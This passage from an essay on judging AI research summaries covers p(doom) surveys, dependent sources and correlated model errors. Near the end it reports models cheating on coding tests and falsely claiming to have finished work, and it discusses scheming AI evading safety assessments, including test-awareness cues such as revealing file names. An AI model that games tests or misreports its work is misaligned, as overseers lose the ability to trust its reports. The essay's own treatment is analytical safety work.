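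The context of the original remark can also disappear. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes a 2023 interview in which someone asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She replied, "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". A list that recorded her p(doom) as 20% would leave out her obvious reluctance and present her estimate of her own chance of dying from AI as the chance that everyone does.

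PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, keeps a list of p(doom) values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first released in 2025) uses values from that list to illustrate an economic model. The paper puts Hinton at 50%, compared with 10–20% in Axios. He may have given both figures, at different times or about different events, but a reader who saw only one source would have no reason to suspect that the other figure existed.

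The model breaks p(doom) into four probabilities. Transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions from humans with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, p₄ is the probability that the AI cannot correct them when circumstances change. Catastrophe can happen in two ways, so

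p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Two of the paper's scenarios produce almost the same p(doom). In one, which it matches to Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, all four probabilities are 0.5. The other, which it matches to Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25%, has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5. The outcomes follow from the formula's branches:

| Outcome | All four at 0.5 | AI certain, takeover unlikely |
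|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI never arrives | 50% | 0% |
| It arrives but humans keep control | 25% | 70% |
| It takes over and things go well | 6% | 10.5% |
| Catastrophe | 19% | 19.5% |

Someone who believed the left-hand column would probably want to know whether transformative AI is coming at all, while someone who believed the right-hand one would care most about keeping humans in control. Reporting only that they both say about 20% would hide nearly everything they disagree about.

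Growiec and Prettner call the experts' numbers guesstimates, and they warn readers in a note under their table not to attribute the four component probabilities to the people named. But the names are in the same rows as the probabilities, so an AI tool that extracted a row without the note could easily report that Bengio sees a 50% chance of AI takeover.

Growiec and Prettner also give 2047 as the expected date for transformative AI, citing a survey by Grace and colleagues. They define transformative AI as machines that outperform humans at every economically valuable task and could therefore automate all human labour. The 2047 date comes from the survey's question about tasks, which fits the first half of that definition. The paper doesn't mention the 2116 date from the question about automating all occupations, which fits the second half. It lists 2047 among other forecasts in support of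 a "growing consensus" that transformative AI is approaching fast.

### Should anyone base policy on these numbers?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They point out that forecasters can usually justify a probability with past cases or a theory. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and nobody has a theory that predicts it as the theory of orbits predicts an asteroid's path. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell whose judgement is good.

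A forecaster's record on ordinary questions does not solve this problem. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters whose real chance is 1 in 10,000. There is a 99% chance that none of them happens. A common way to score forecasts squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 if the event does not happen. If none of the disasters happens, the forecaster's penalty is 0.0001 per question, on a scale where the worst possible is 1. Someone who gave the correct probabilities would do better by less than 0.0001 per question, so overestimating the risk a hundredfold barely changes the score.

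Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk is large or small. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ to the broader objection that such guesses have no sound basis. She argues that every AI policy already depends on a guess about the future. A government that rushes a technology has guessed that its harms are small, even if it never writes down a probability. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also says the forecasts are rough and nobody should rely on the exact numbers.

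Describing expert opinion only in words can hide disagreement. Hendrycks and Bengio could both sign a statement that AI poses a serious risk, though Growiec and Prettner's table puts Hendrycks's estimate above 80% and Bengio's at 20%. Reporting the numbers shows this difference if the summary gives the spread and not only the average.

Some decisions need only a rough estimate. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. The researchers' median of 5% and mean of 14% are both above that threshold, so there is no need to choose between them. But the superforecasters' figure in Growiec and Prettner's table is 0.38%, which is below it. The disagreement between groups then matters far more than the precision of either group's estimate. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk would be tolerable rather than predicting p(doom). In their model, even a low probability of extinction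 justifies heavy spending on safety. This holds even if the value of extra wealth has no upper limit, although the expected gains from transformative AI can then outweigh the expected loss from extinction.

As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a survey cannot measure AI risk the way crash records measure the danger of driving. Grace is right that it can measure what researchers believe, and her surveys disproved the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried. An AI summary can report those beliefs accurately, along with the question asked and the spread of answers, without treating the beliefs as a measurement of the risk.

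### When a language model does the scoring

Researchers have started to use language models to collect and score opinions about AI. For his survey, Field had Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. He then turned the top nine objections into statements for 111 experts to rate. This is a sensible use of a language model, since people wrote the final statements and experts could disagree with them. But if Claude overlooked a common objection, the survey could not measure how many experts held it.

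A project on the discussion site LessWrong used AI to score US politicians' views on advanced AI. Readers objected that the scoring was noisy, meaning it had a lot of random error. Noise matters most for politicians who have said little about AI. Suppose the score for one statement is typically off by one point on a five-point scale. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 statements reduces the typical error to a quarter of a point, but the score of a politician with only one statement is still typically off by a full point. The politicians at the top and bottom of such a ranking may therefore be there only because they have rarely mentioned AI.

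Averaging does not remove an error that affects every statement in the same way. If a model counts any mention of competition with China as support for faster AI development, a politician who mentions it 16 times will get a precise but wrong score. Hedged remarks are the hardest to score. In a study by Kucuk and colleagues, language models' ratings of quotations from cognitive science agreed well overall but poorly in the middle of the range, where many politicians' remarks on AI probably fall.

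Models could also be biased in favour of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, a study from January 2026, found that models recommended AI-related options disproportionately often when people asked for advice, and that they overestimated salaries for AI jobs relative to similar jobs outside AI. The study did not measure views on risk. A model with this bias might play down experts' warnings about AI, but it might also exaggerate them, since favouring AI careers and exaggerating AI risk both treat AI as unusually important.

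No published controlled test seems to have measured how accurately AI tools summarize the alignment literature. The argument that these tools make contested claims about alignment look better supported than they are therefore rests on evidence from other areas, mainly medicine, climate science and public controversies. Summaries could be worse for alignment, for example because the field relies on forum posts and lacks settled results. The field's smaller size could also make them better, since a tool might be able to read more of what matters.

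Such a test would be fairly easy to build from the surveys. Researchers could ask several tools what AI researchers think about the chance of human extinction, then check whether each reply gives the survey question's wording, the number of respondents and the spread of their answers. They could run the test once with only the survey reports available and once with the news stories added. Grace and colleagues published the counts, so graders could score every reply without knowing how dangerous AI is.

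## When do many agreeing sources count as one?

Agreeing sources count as one when the later ones would have repeated the first whether or not it was right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, reached this conclusion by asking how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Counting how many other experts take each side can mislead, because one of the two may be a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the question by polling them. Similarly, a fourth person who repeats a rumour adds nothing if all four uncritically accepted it from one source.

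### Leaders and followers

In Goldman's proof, when a leader and a follower both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio for the pair is

ratio for the leader × P(follower agrees, if the leader is right) ÷ P(follower agrees, if the leader is wrong),

where P stands for probability. A blind follower is certain to agree in both cases, so the division gives 1 and the pair is worth exactly as much as the leader alone. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the figure is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the leader. An AI tool that usually repeats one popular article about expert opinion, and would do so just as often if the article were mistaken, is a reflector in this sense.

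Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and experts endorse such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% when they are false. One endorsement doubles the odds, which raises the reader's confidence to 67%. A second expert's endorsement doubles the odds again, raising confidence to 80%, if that expert investigated separately, but it adds nothing if they blindly followed the first. In an intermediate case, the second expert would back the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong, so the odds rise by half and confidence reaches 75%.

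Partly independent followers therefore add some evidence, as Goldman accepts. A second scientist might reach the same belief through a separate experiment. Or she might listen to the first scientist's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. To judge how dependent two experts are, we need to know how often they would agree on a mistake. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show dependence, because two good experts will often agree simply because both are right.

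The philosopher John Pollock, whose reply Goldman reports in a footnote, thought that counting experts was a reasonable default. He argued that if we know nothing about how two experts influence each other, we should assume that they don't. This puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges dependence. The default helps less when a reader knows that sources are connected, for example that eight of ten reports cite the same survey.

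People who defer to an expert may have chosen her well. If a hundred engineers defer to one colleague because her earlier predictions came true, their deference is good evidence that she is reliable. That evidence is useful only to a reader who doesn't already know her record.

Goldman concludes that when experts are split, the smaller group can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not trust creationists more than evolutionary scientists even if the creationists outnumbered them.

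### The effective number of sources

Most groups of experts fall somewhere between full independence and blind following. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such a group is worth when its members give numerical estimates. They showed that sources with correlated errors carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For k equally good estimates, with a correlation of r between the errors of every pair, the effective number of sources is

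n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

n equals k when r is 0, because one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and n is 1 when r is 1, because all the sources make the same error.

An example shows where the formula comes from. Ten researchers estimate the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and each is typically off by ten years. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the square of the typical error, which here is 100. If r is 0.6, 60 of that 100 comes from errors the researchers share and 40 from individual quirks. Averaging the ten estimates cuts the individual part from 40 to 4 but leaves the shared part at 60. The average therefore has a variance of 64 and is typically off by eight years. The average of ten independent estimates would have a variance of 10 and typically be off by about three years. The ten correlated researchers count as 100 ÷ 64, or about 1.6, independent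 ones.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 2 sources count as | 10 sources count as | 100 sources count as | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/r, however many a reader adds. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising how little an extra expert usually contributes when the experts are correlated.

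The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the sources don't all lean the same way on average. Clemen and Winkler focused on errors that follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve for several quantities at once), which they thought would often be a reasonable approximation. The assumption of equal correlation probably doesn't hold for opinions on AI risk, because experts in the same camp will share more errors than experts in different camps.

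Unequal correlations matter most when a reader knows who copied whom. If nine of ten reports are exact copies and the tenth is independent, the average correlation between pairs is 0.8, and the formula says that a plain average of the ten is worth 1.2 sources. But a reader who knows about the copying can treat the nine as one report and give the tenth equal weight, which makes the set worth two sources.

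It is harder to say what r usually is. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

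Putting these figures into the formula would undercount the sources, because they measure the correlation between the experts' forecasts, not between their errors. Good forecasts rise together in years when sales rise. If half of the variation in the Time forecasts reflected real changes in sales, an error correlation of only 0.2 would make the forecasts correlate at 0.6. Ten experts would then count as 3.6 sources using the error correlation, rather than 1.6 using the forecast correlation.

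Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts agree. Each expert combines several pieces of evidence, giving each some weight and adding some random error. The correlation between the pieces of evidence is central to how much the experts agree. Two experts who rely on completely different evidence will still give similar answers if both sets of evidence tend to point the same way. Random error makes experts less correlated, so a group of careless experts can look more independent than a group of careful ones. A low correlation is therefore valuable only if the experts are also accurate.

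### A belief that grew from one laboratory

People who count papers seldom know how correlated the papers are, and citations can make it hard to find out. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, mapped the citations behind the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and found 675 relevant citations among them. These citations formed 220,553 chains from paper to paper that supported the belief and 28 that were critical of it.

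The experimental base was much smaller. Greenberg used a network calculation, similar to those behind search engines, to find the ten most authoritative papers. Only four reported data on whether the protein was in patients' muscle fibres. All four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six were a review and five experiments on animals or cell cultures.

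Another six papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Later authors mostly ignored the six critical papers, which received 6% of the 214 citations to the ten papers with data. The four supportive papers received the rest. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so dislike of rival researchers does not explain the neglect.

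The belief spread largely through review articles. A single review with no new data lay on 63% of all the citation chains, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Authors also made some claims sound more certain as they passed them on. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers claimed that a study had confirmed the belief, although the study had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

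The distortions also appeared in successful grant proposals. Greenberg obtained copies of nine from the US National Institutes of Health, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or stated as fact claims their sources did not support.

In Goldman's terms, followers wrote most of the 242 papers, and many of them probably never saw the contrary data. If a deep research tool had existed in 2007, it could have answered a question about the belief with a dozen real references that all led back to one laboratory. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors cited the critical data as readily as the supportive data, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the most authoritative.

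Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and a claim can be right even if its supporters cite badly. He accepts that many widely repeated medical beliefs rest on sound data, and that authors often repeat them because they reasonably trust their colleagues. He also studied only one claim, and deciding whether a sentence supports it takes judgement, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Other researchers have found related patterns. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that papers finding harm to human health from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that found none. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes how surgeons who believed in an operation cited one another heavily, while a paper that cast doubt on it received only two citations.

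### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A reader who doubts one AI summary can ask a second tool, but this helps less if the two tools tend to make the same mistakes. No published study seems to have measured how correlated tools' mistakes are when they summarize expert opinion, though researchers have measured this for simpler tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, which answered questions with up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

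Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail on the same question and is not the r in Clemen and Winkler's formula. Some of the agreement may also have innocent causes. A question can have one tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same error. The same doubts apply to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong in a test of more than 12,000, sometimes all choosing the same answer.

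A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the team rated 450 of the pairings by hand. A model's error was the gap between its rating and the human one. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. If the same correlation held for AI summaries, three tools would count as 1.3 independent sources and ten as 1.5. The 0.65 figure is probably too high, because whenever the human rater misjudged a résumé, all the models' errors would have shifted in the same direction.

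In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. The first five counted as about 2.0, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6.

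The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. According to Kohli's simulation, nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of language questions, the panel did worse than its best member. Using models from different companies did not make their errors independent. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with the best model from each developer counted as only 1.9 independent models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

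People seemed about twice as independent, but that comparison is weak. Kohli drew simulated panels from the overall distribution of answers rather than following individuals from question to question, so the panels can't show whether some people tend to err together. The majority answer is also only a stand-in for the truth, and where the sentences are ambiguous, models may have good reason to reject it unanimously.

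Asking several tools is still worthwhile, partly because disagreement is a useful warning. In Kohli's main experiment, a typical model was right about 68% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but when any dissented, the majority was right only 63%. A unanimous answer was much better evidence than one model's answer. But it was wrong about once in 11 cases, while independent models would have been unanimously wrong about once in 5,000.

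These experiments tested models that are now old, and used short questions rather than research reports. Deep research tools may be more independent of one another than these models were, because their search systems can find different sources, or less independent if they all find the same widely copied article. Researchers cannot measure the correlation this way for contested claims about alignment, because they have no answer key to identify the errors. They could measure it for the narrower question of what a published survey found.

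### Ten alignment papers with one assumption

The same problem could affect decisions about whether to release an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on how to align their successors. The plan combines many pieces of research into an overall safety assessment, a single judgement of how likely the next system is to be safe. In their version, the assessment estimates the probability that the system is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

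Suppose AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. The risk looks very low if the papers are independent, but all ten may rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains a language model's behaviour by the characters it learned to imitate in training. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be unsound. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this shared reliance can lead to far too much confidence in the overall assessment, even if each paper is correct and its stated uncertainty is honest.

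They give no figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. Assessors start with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and ten tests find nothing. Each test always clears a system that is not scheming. If the theory is right, each test has a 50% chance of catching a schemer. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case none of the tests can catch one. Each paper can therefore truthfully report a 55% chance of missing a schemer (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). An assessor who treats the ten papers as independent raises 0.55 to the tenth power and concludes that the chance of scheming has fallen to about 0.06%.

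The correct answer is about 2.5%, roughly 40 times as high, because a schemer would pass all ten tests whenever the theory was wrong. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce that figure. A single test that didn't depend on the theory and had a 50% chance of catching a schemer would cut it roughly in half. Engineers face the same problem when hard water jams two valves in a water heater at once.

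An assessor who knew about the shared theory could correct for it. But some shared assumptions are hard to notice, and checking the papers in pairs may not reveal them. For example, suppose someone flips two coins and notes whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be related in this way, which a formula based on the correlation between pairs would miss. The relationships can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

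Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research because many of the agents writing it would be copies of one model, or would share training data and methods. Agents trained with the same automated scoring system would inherit its biases. AI agents would also produce far more papers, so human reviewers would have more relationships to trace and less time for each paper.

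The errors could also be harder to spot. Training on human approval leaves some mistakes behind, and agents may make others that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Later, agents may offer arguments that people cannot follow. If agents also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure could affect every later paper that uses it.

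Researchers would normally find such errors by trying the system out. Developers who want to improve a model's abilities can train it, score it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models that they have deliberately misaligned, and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much these reveal about what a powerful system would do. Ten papers can also all make the same mistake in that judgement.

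All of this is argument, since Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how correlated AI-written alignment papers are or compare them with human ones. They cite evidence that current models make errors on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models behave badly, but not that they make the same mistakes. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Kohli make the argument more plausible, because even models from different companies shared many errors. But the models in those experiments chose answers from a short list, which is very different from writing a research paper.

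Human research has the same weakness, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers share assumptions and methods, and reviewers share biases. People wrote all the papers in Greenberg's network, for example. AI might help, because a developer could cheaply assign agents to repeat a key experiment under different assumptions or trace a popular claim back to its original data. Researchers could test whether agents can then weigh the results properly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of related events, since an agent that wrongly treated the events as independent would get the combined probabilities wrong.

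## How much should a researcher discount an AI summary?

How much to discount an AI summary depends on the type of claim. A researcher can give considerable weight to the summary's account of what one paper reports, but very little to a claim that a whole field agrees until they have found out what that claim is based on.

Discounting a summary means treating it as weaker evidence, which moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1. At a ratio of 1, the summary does not change the reader's opinion. Discounting a summary is different from disbelieving it. A researcher who thinks a claim is 30% likely and gives no weight to a tool's "yes" stays at 30% rather than dropping to 10%.

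### Why one rate does not fit every claim

AI tools are much more reliable at some tasks than at others. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a review of 19 studies, found that language models missed a median of 91% of the relevant papers when they searched. They made mistakes in a median of 27% of judgements about a study's risk of bias and 14% of data extractions.

Those studies mostly tested older models. Newer ones such as GPT-5 extract facts much better, but recent research tools still materially overstated many of their main conclusions in the test by Singha Roy and colleagues. Halving the weight of everything would therefore discount the extracted facts too much and the conclusions too little.

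| Claim in the summary | How to check it | Weight before checking |
|---|---|---|
| A paper exists | Find it in a database and open it | High if the tool takes references from a database, low if the model writes them from memory |
| A number appears in a paper | Find the number and read what it measures | Fairly high |
| A paper supports a conclusion | Read the results and the stated limits | Moderate |
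| The evidence is strong | Look for independent data and read the critics | Low |
| The field agrees | Find a survey and see who answered it | Very low |

Anyone can check whether a paper exists or contains a number, but saying whether the field agrees takes judgement, because someone has to decide who belongs to the field and how much agreement is enough. Correct facts can make that judgement look verified. For example, an AI tool might write that alignment researchers are optimistic and cite a survey's date, sample size and average answer. All three could be right even if the survey does not show optimism.

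### Trace the claim and restore its wording

Researchers should first check the claims that would change a decision if they were wrong. For the researcher writing a grant proposal, these include "most experts expect interpretability to scale" but probably not the year a laboratory published its first interpretability paper.

After finding the cited page, the researcher should follow any citations in it back to whoever collected the data or first made the argument, and check that the paper hasn't been retracted. Zoologists at the University of Cambridge warn that people writing systematic reviews already cite retracted papers unknowingly, and that most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after notification.

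The next step is to restore the hedges and scope that the summary dropped. If the tool's only source is CaML's poll, "most experts expect interpretability to scale" should become something like "On average, 14 researchers were close to neutral on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide from interpretability tools, and their answers varied widely."

A researcher could have another AI check the summary. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of checking works with 162 people, who judged answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

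People took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article, 33.0 with paragraphs and 25.4 with the AI explanation. Overall accuracy was similar, at 81–86%, but the published averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they had the AI explanation, compared with about 26% with the full article and 19% with paragraphs. The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

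When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation, and seemed to do somewhat better than those with relevant paragraphs. A few relevant paragraphs are therefore enough to check a number, but checking a claim about what experts think usually requires the whole source.

Once a researcher has read the source, an AI summary of it adds almost no further evidence. Counting both would be like counting the guru in Goldman's example and a follower who believes whatever the guru says as two experts.

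### What an audit of 20 claims can establish

A researcher can estimate how reliable a report's claims are overall by auditing a random sample. The researcher decides what counts as an error, numbers every claim, picks 20 with a random number generator and checks each against its source. Tracing only the most important claims reveals little about the others, because the most important claims aren't a random sample.

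If a researcher checks 20 of a tool's claims and all are right, the tool's error rate could still be as high as about 14%. That is the upper 95% bound, because a tool with a 14% error rate has a 5% chance of getting 20 claims in a row right (0.86 to the 20th power). The result is stronger evidence against higher error rates. At the 20% rate that Tay's estimate implies for the best research tools of 2025, a tool would get 20 in a row right only about 1% of the time.

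If three of the 20 claims are wrong, the observed error rate is 15%. A researcher who initially thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should expect a slightly higher rate. Adding one to the errors and two to the claims gives that expected rate, 4 ÷ 22, or about 18%. The upper 95% bound is about 34%.

These figures assume that the researcher spots every error. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article missed a quarter of the errors. A researcher who misses the same share should raise the bound after a clean audit from 14% to about 19%. An audit also counts a wrong date and a wrong conclusion as one error each, so the researcher should record how serious each error is.

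An audit of 20 claims is too small to show that a tool is excellent. A tool with a 3% error rate would make no errors in such an audit 54% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%, a researcher would have to check 99 claims and find no errors.

An audit of this kind can't reveal omitted papers, because it samples only claims in the report. Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many papers are missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tool finds 30 relevant papers and another finds 20, 10 of which the first also found. The first tool found half of the second tool's papers, so it probably found about half of all relevant papers, which suggests a total of about 60. Together the tools found 40, so about 20 are missing. If both tools favour the same famous papers, their results will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

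### Ask the opposite question

A researcher who asks "Is it true that most alignment researchers expect interpretability to keep catching deception?" should also ask "Is it false that...?" in a new conversation. If the tool answers "yes" both times, its answers are following the wording of the question, and the researcher should give neither any weight.

Asking whether a claim is true and then whether it is false makes a cleaner test than asking two loose paraphrases of one question. As *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out, paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, so different answers to them can both be right. The true and false forms are logical opposites, so a reader can tell when the answers conflict.

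According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a negative question can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. To limit this effect, the study used more neutral pairs of phrases in its test questions, such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

An AI model can give different answers to the same question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When they asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. About six in seven of the conflicts between answers to opposite questions would therefore have happened without the change in wording. A researcher should ask each form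 several times before blaming the wording.

Yun and colleagues also found that wording a question in opposite ways had almost no effect on how similar the answers looked or how much their citations overlapped, so a researcher has to compare the conclusions themselves. The effect of wording grew over longer conversations in which the user kept pushing one view, so it is better to start a new conversation for each question.

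A high benchmark score does not replace this check. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that models with good accuracy on each wording could still change their answers between wordings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions correctly most often when the question assumed the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed a falsehood. Nobody knows which assumption is true on a contested claim, so it is best to start with a neutral question.

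Consistency is not accuracy, though. A tool that always repeats the same mistaken article will pass this test every time.

### Change the papers

Because the choice of papers can change a review completely, the researcher should get a second answer based on different papers. One easy way is to tell the tool to exclude every paper it has already cited. Another is to start with the reference list of someone who rejects the claim. If the answer stays the same, it depends less on how the tool selected its sources. If it changes, the literature probably contains a real dispute, which the researcher should describe rather than pick the first answer.

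Readers cannot notice that a summary omits a paper they have never heard of, a problem Lahlou and colleagues call the "bias of ignorance". Someone who works in the field can often name, in a few minutes, several papers that ought to appear. If the tool found only half of them, its claims about the field as a whole deserve a heavy discount, even if its citations are accurate.

### Find the strongest dissent

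The next task is to find the best-informed person who rejects the claim and read that person's own words. Asking a tool for criticisms in general is less useful because it can produce some for almost any claim, including well-established ones. The researcher needs to know whether the critics have evidence or an argument that supporters have not answered.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which reading both sides helped people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, with citations, and the participant could question them. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side the researchers picked at random.

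| Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all participants | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all participants | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Sceptics improved with either debate or a single adviser, and the difference between the two could be chance. Debate's advantage came mainly from people with mainstream views, whom a mistaken single adviser often talked out of a correct answer.

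Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how much they knew. On a measure of the squared gap between confidence and correctness, where lower is better, participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the single-adviser score.

The comparison favours debate, however, because the adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time. In the published counts, participants ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it did not. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate, and a better one would have beaten it. Debate is therefore most useful when the reader cannot tell how reliable the tool is, as is usual with a contested claim.

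A larger project in October 2026 got a similar result with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate looks larger than it is, because guessing would have scored about 50%.

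Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall, from 85.3% to 79.0%. A researcher who sets up a debate between two AI systems should therefore read it rather than ask a third system which side won.

Both experiments used claims with known answers. On a contested claim about alignment, a debate can show readers the best arguments on each side, but nobody can yet measure whether it moves them towards the truth.

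### Count data sets and arguments

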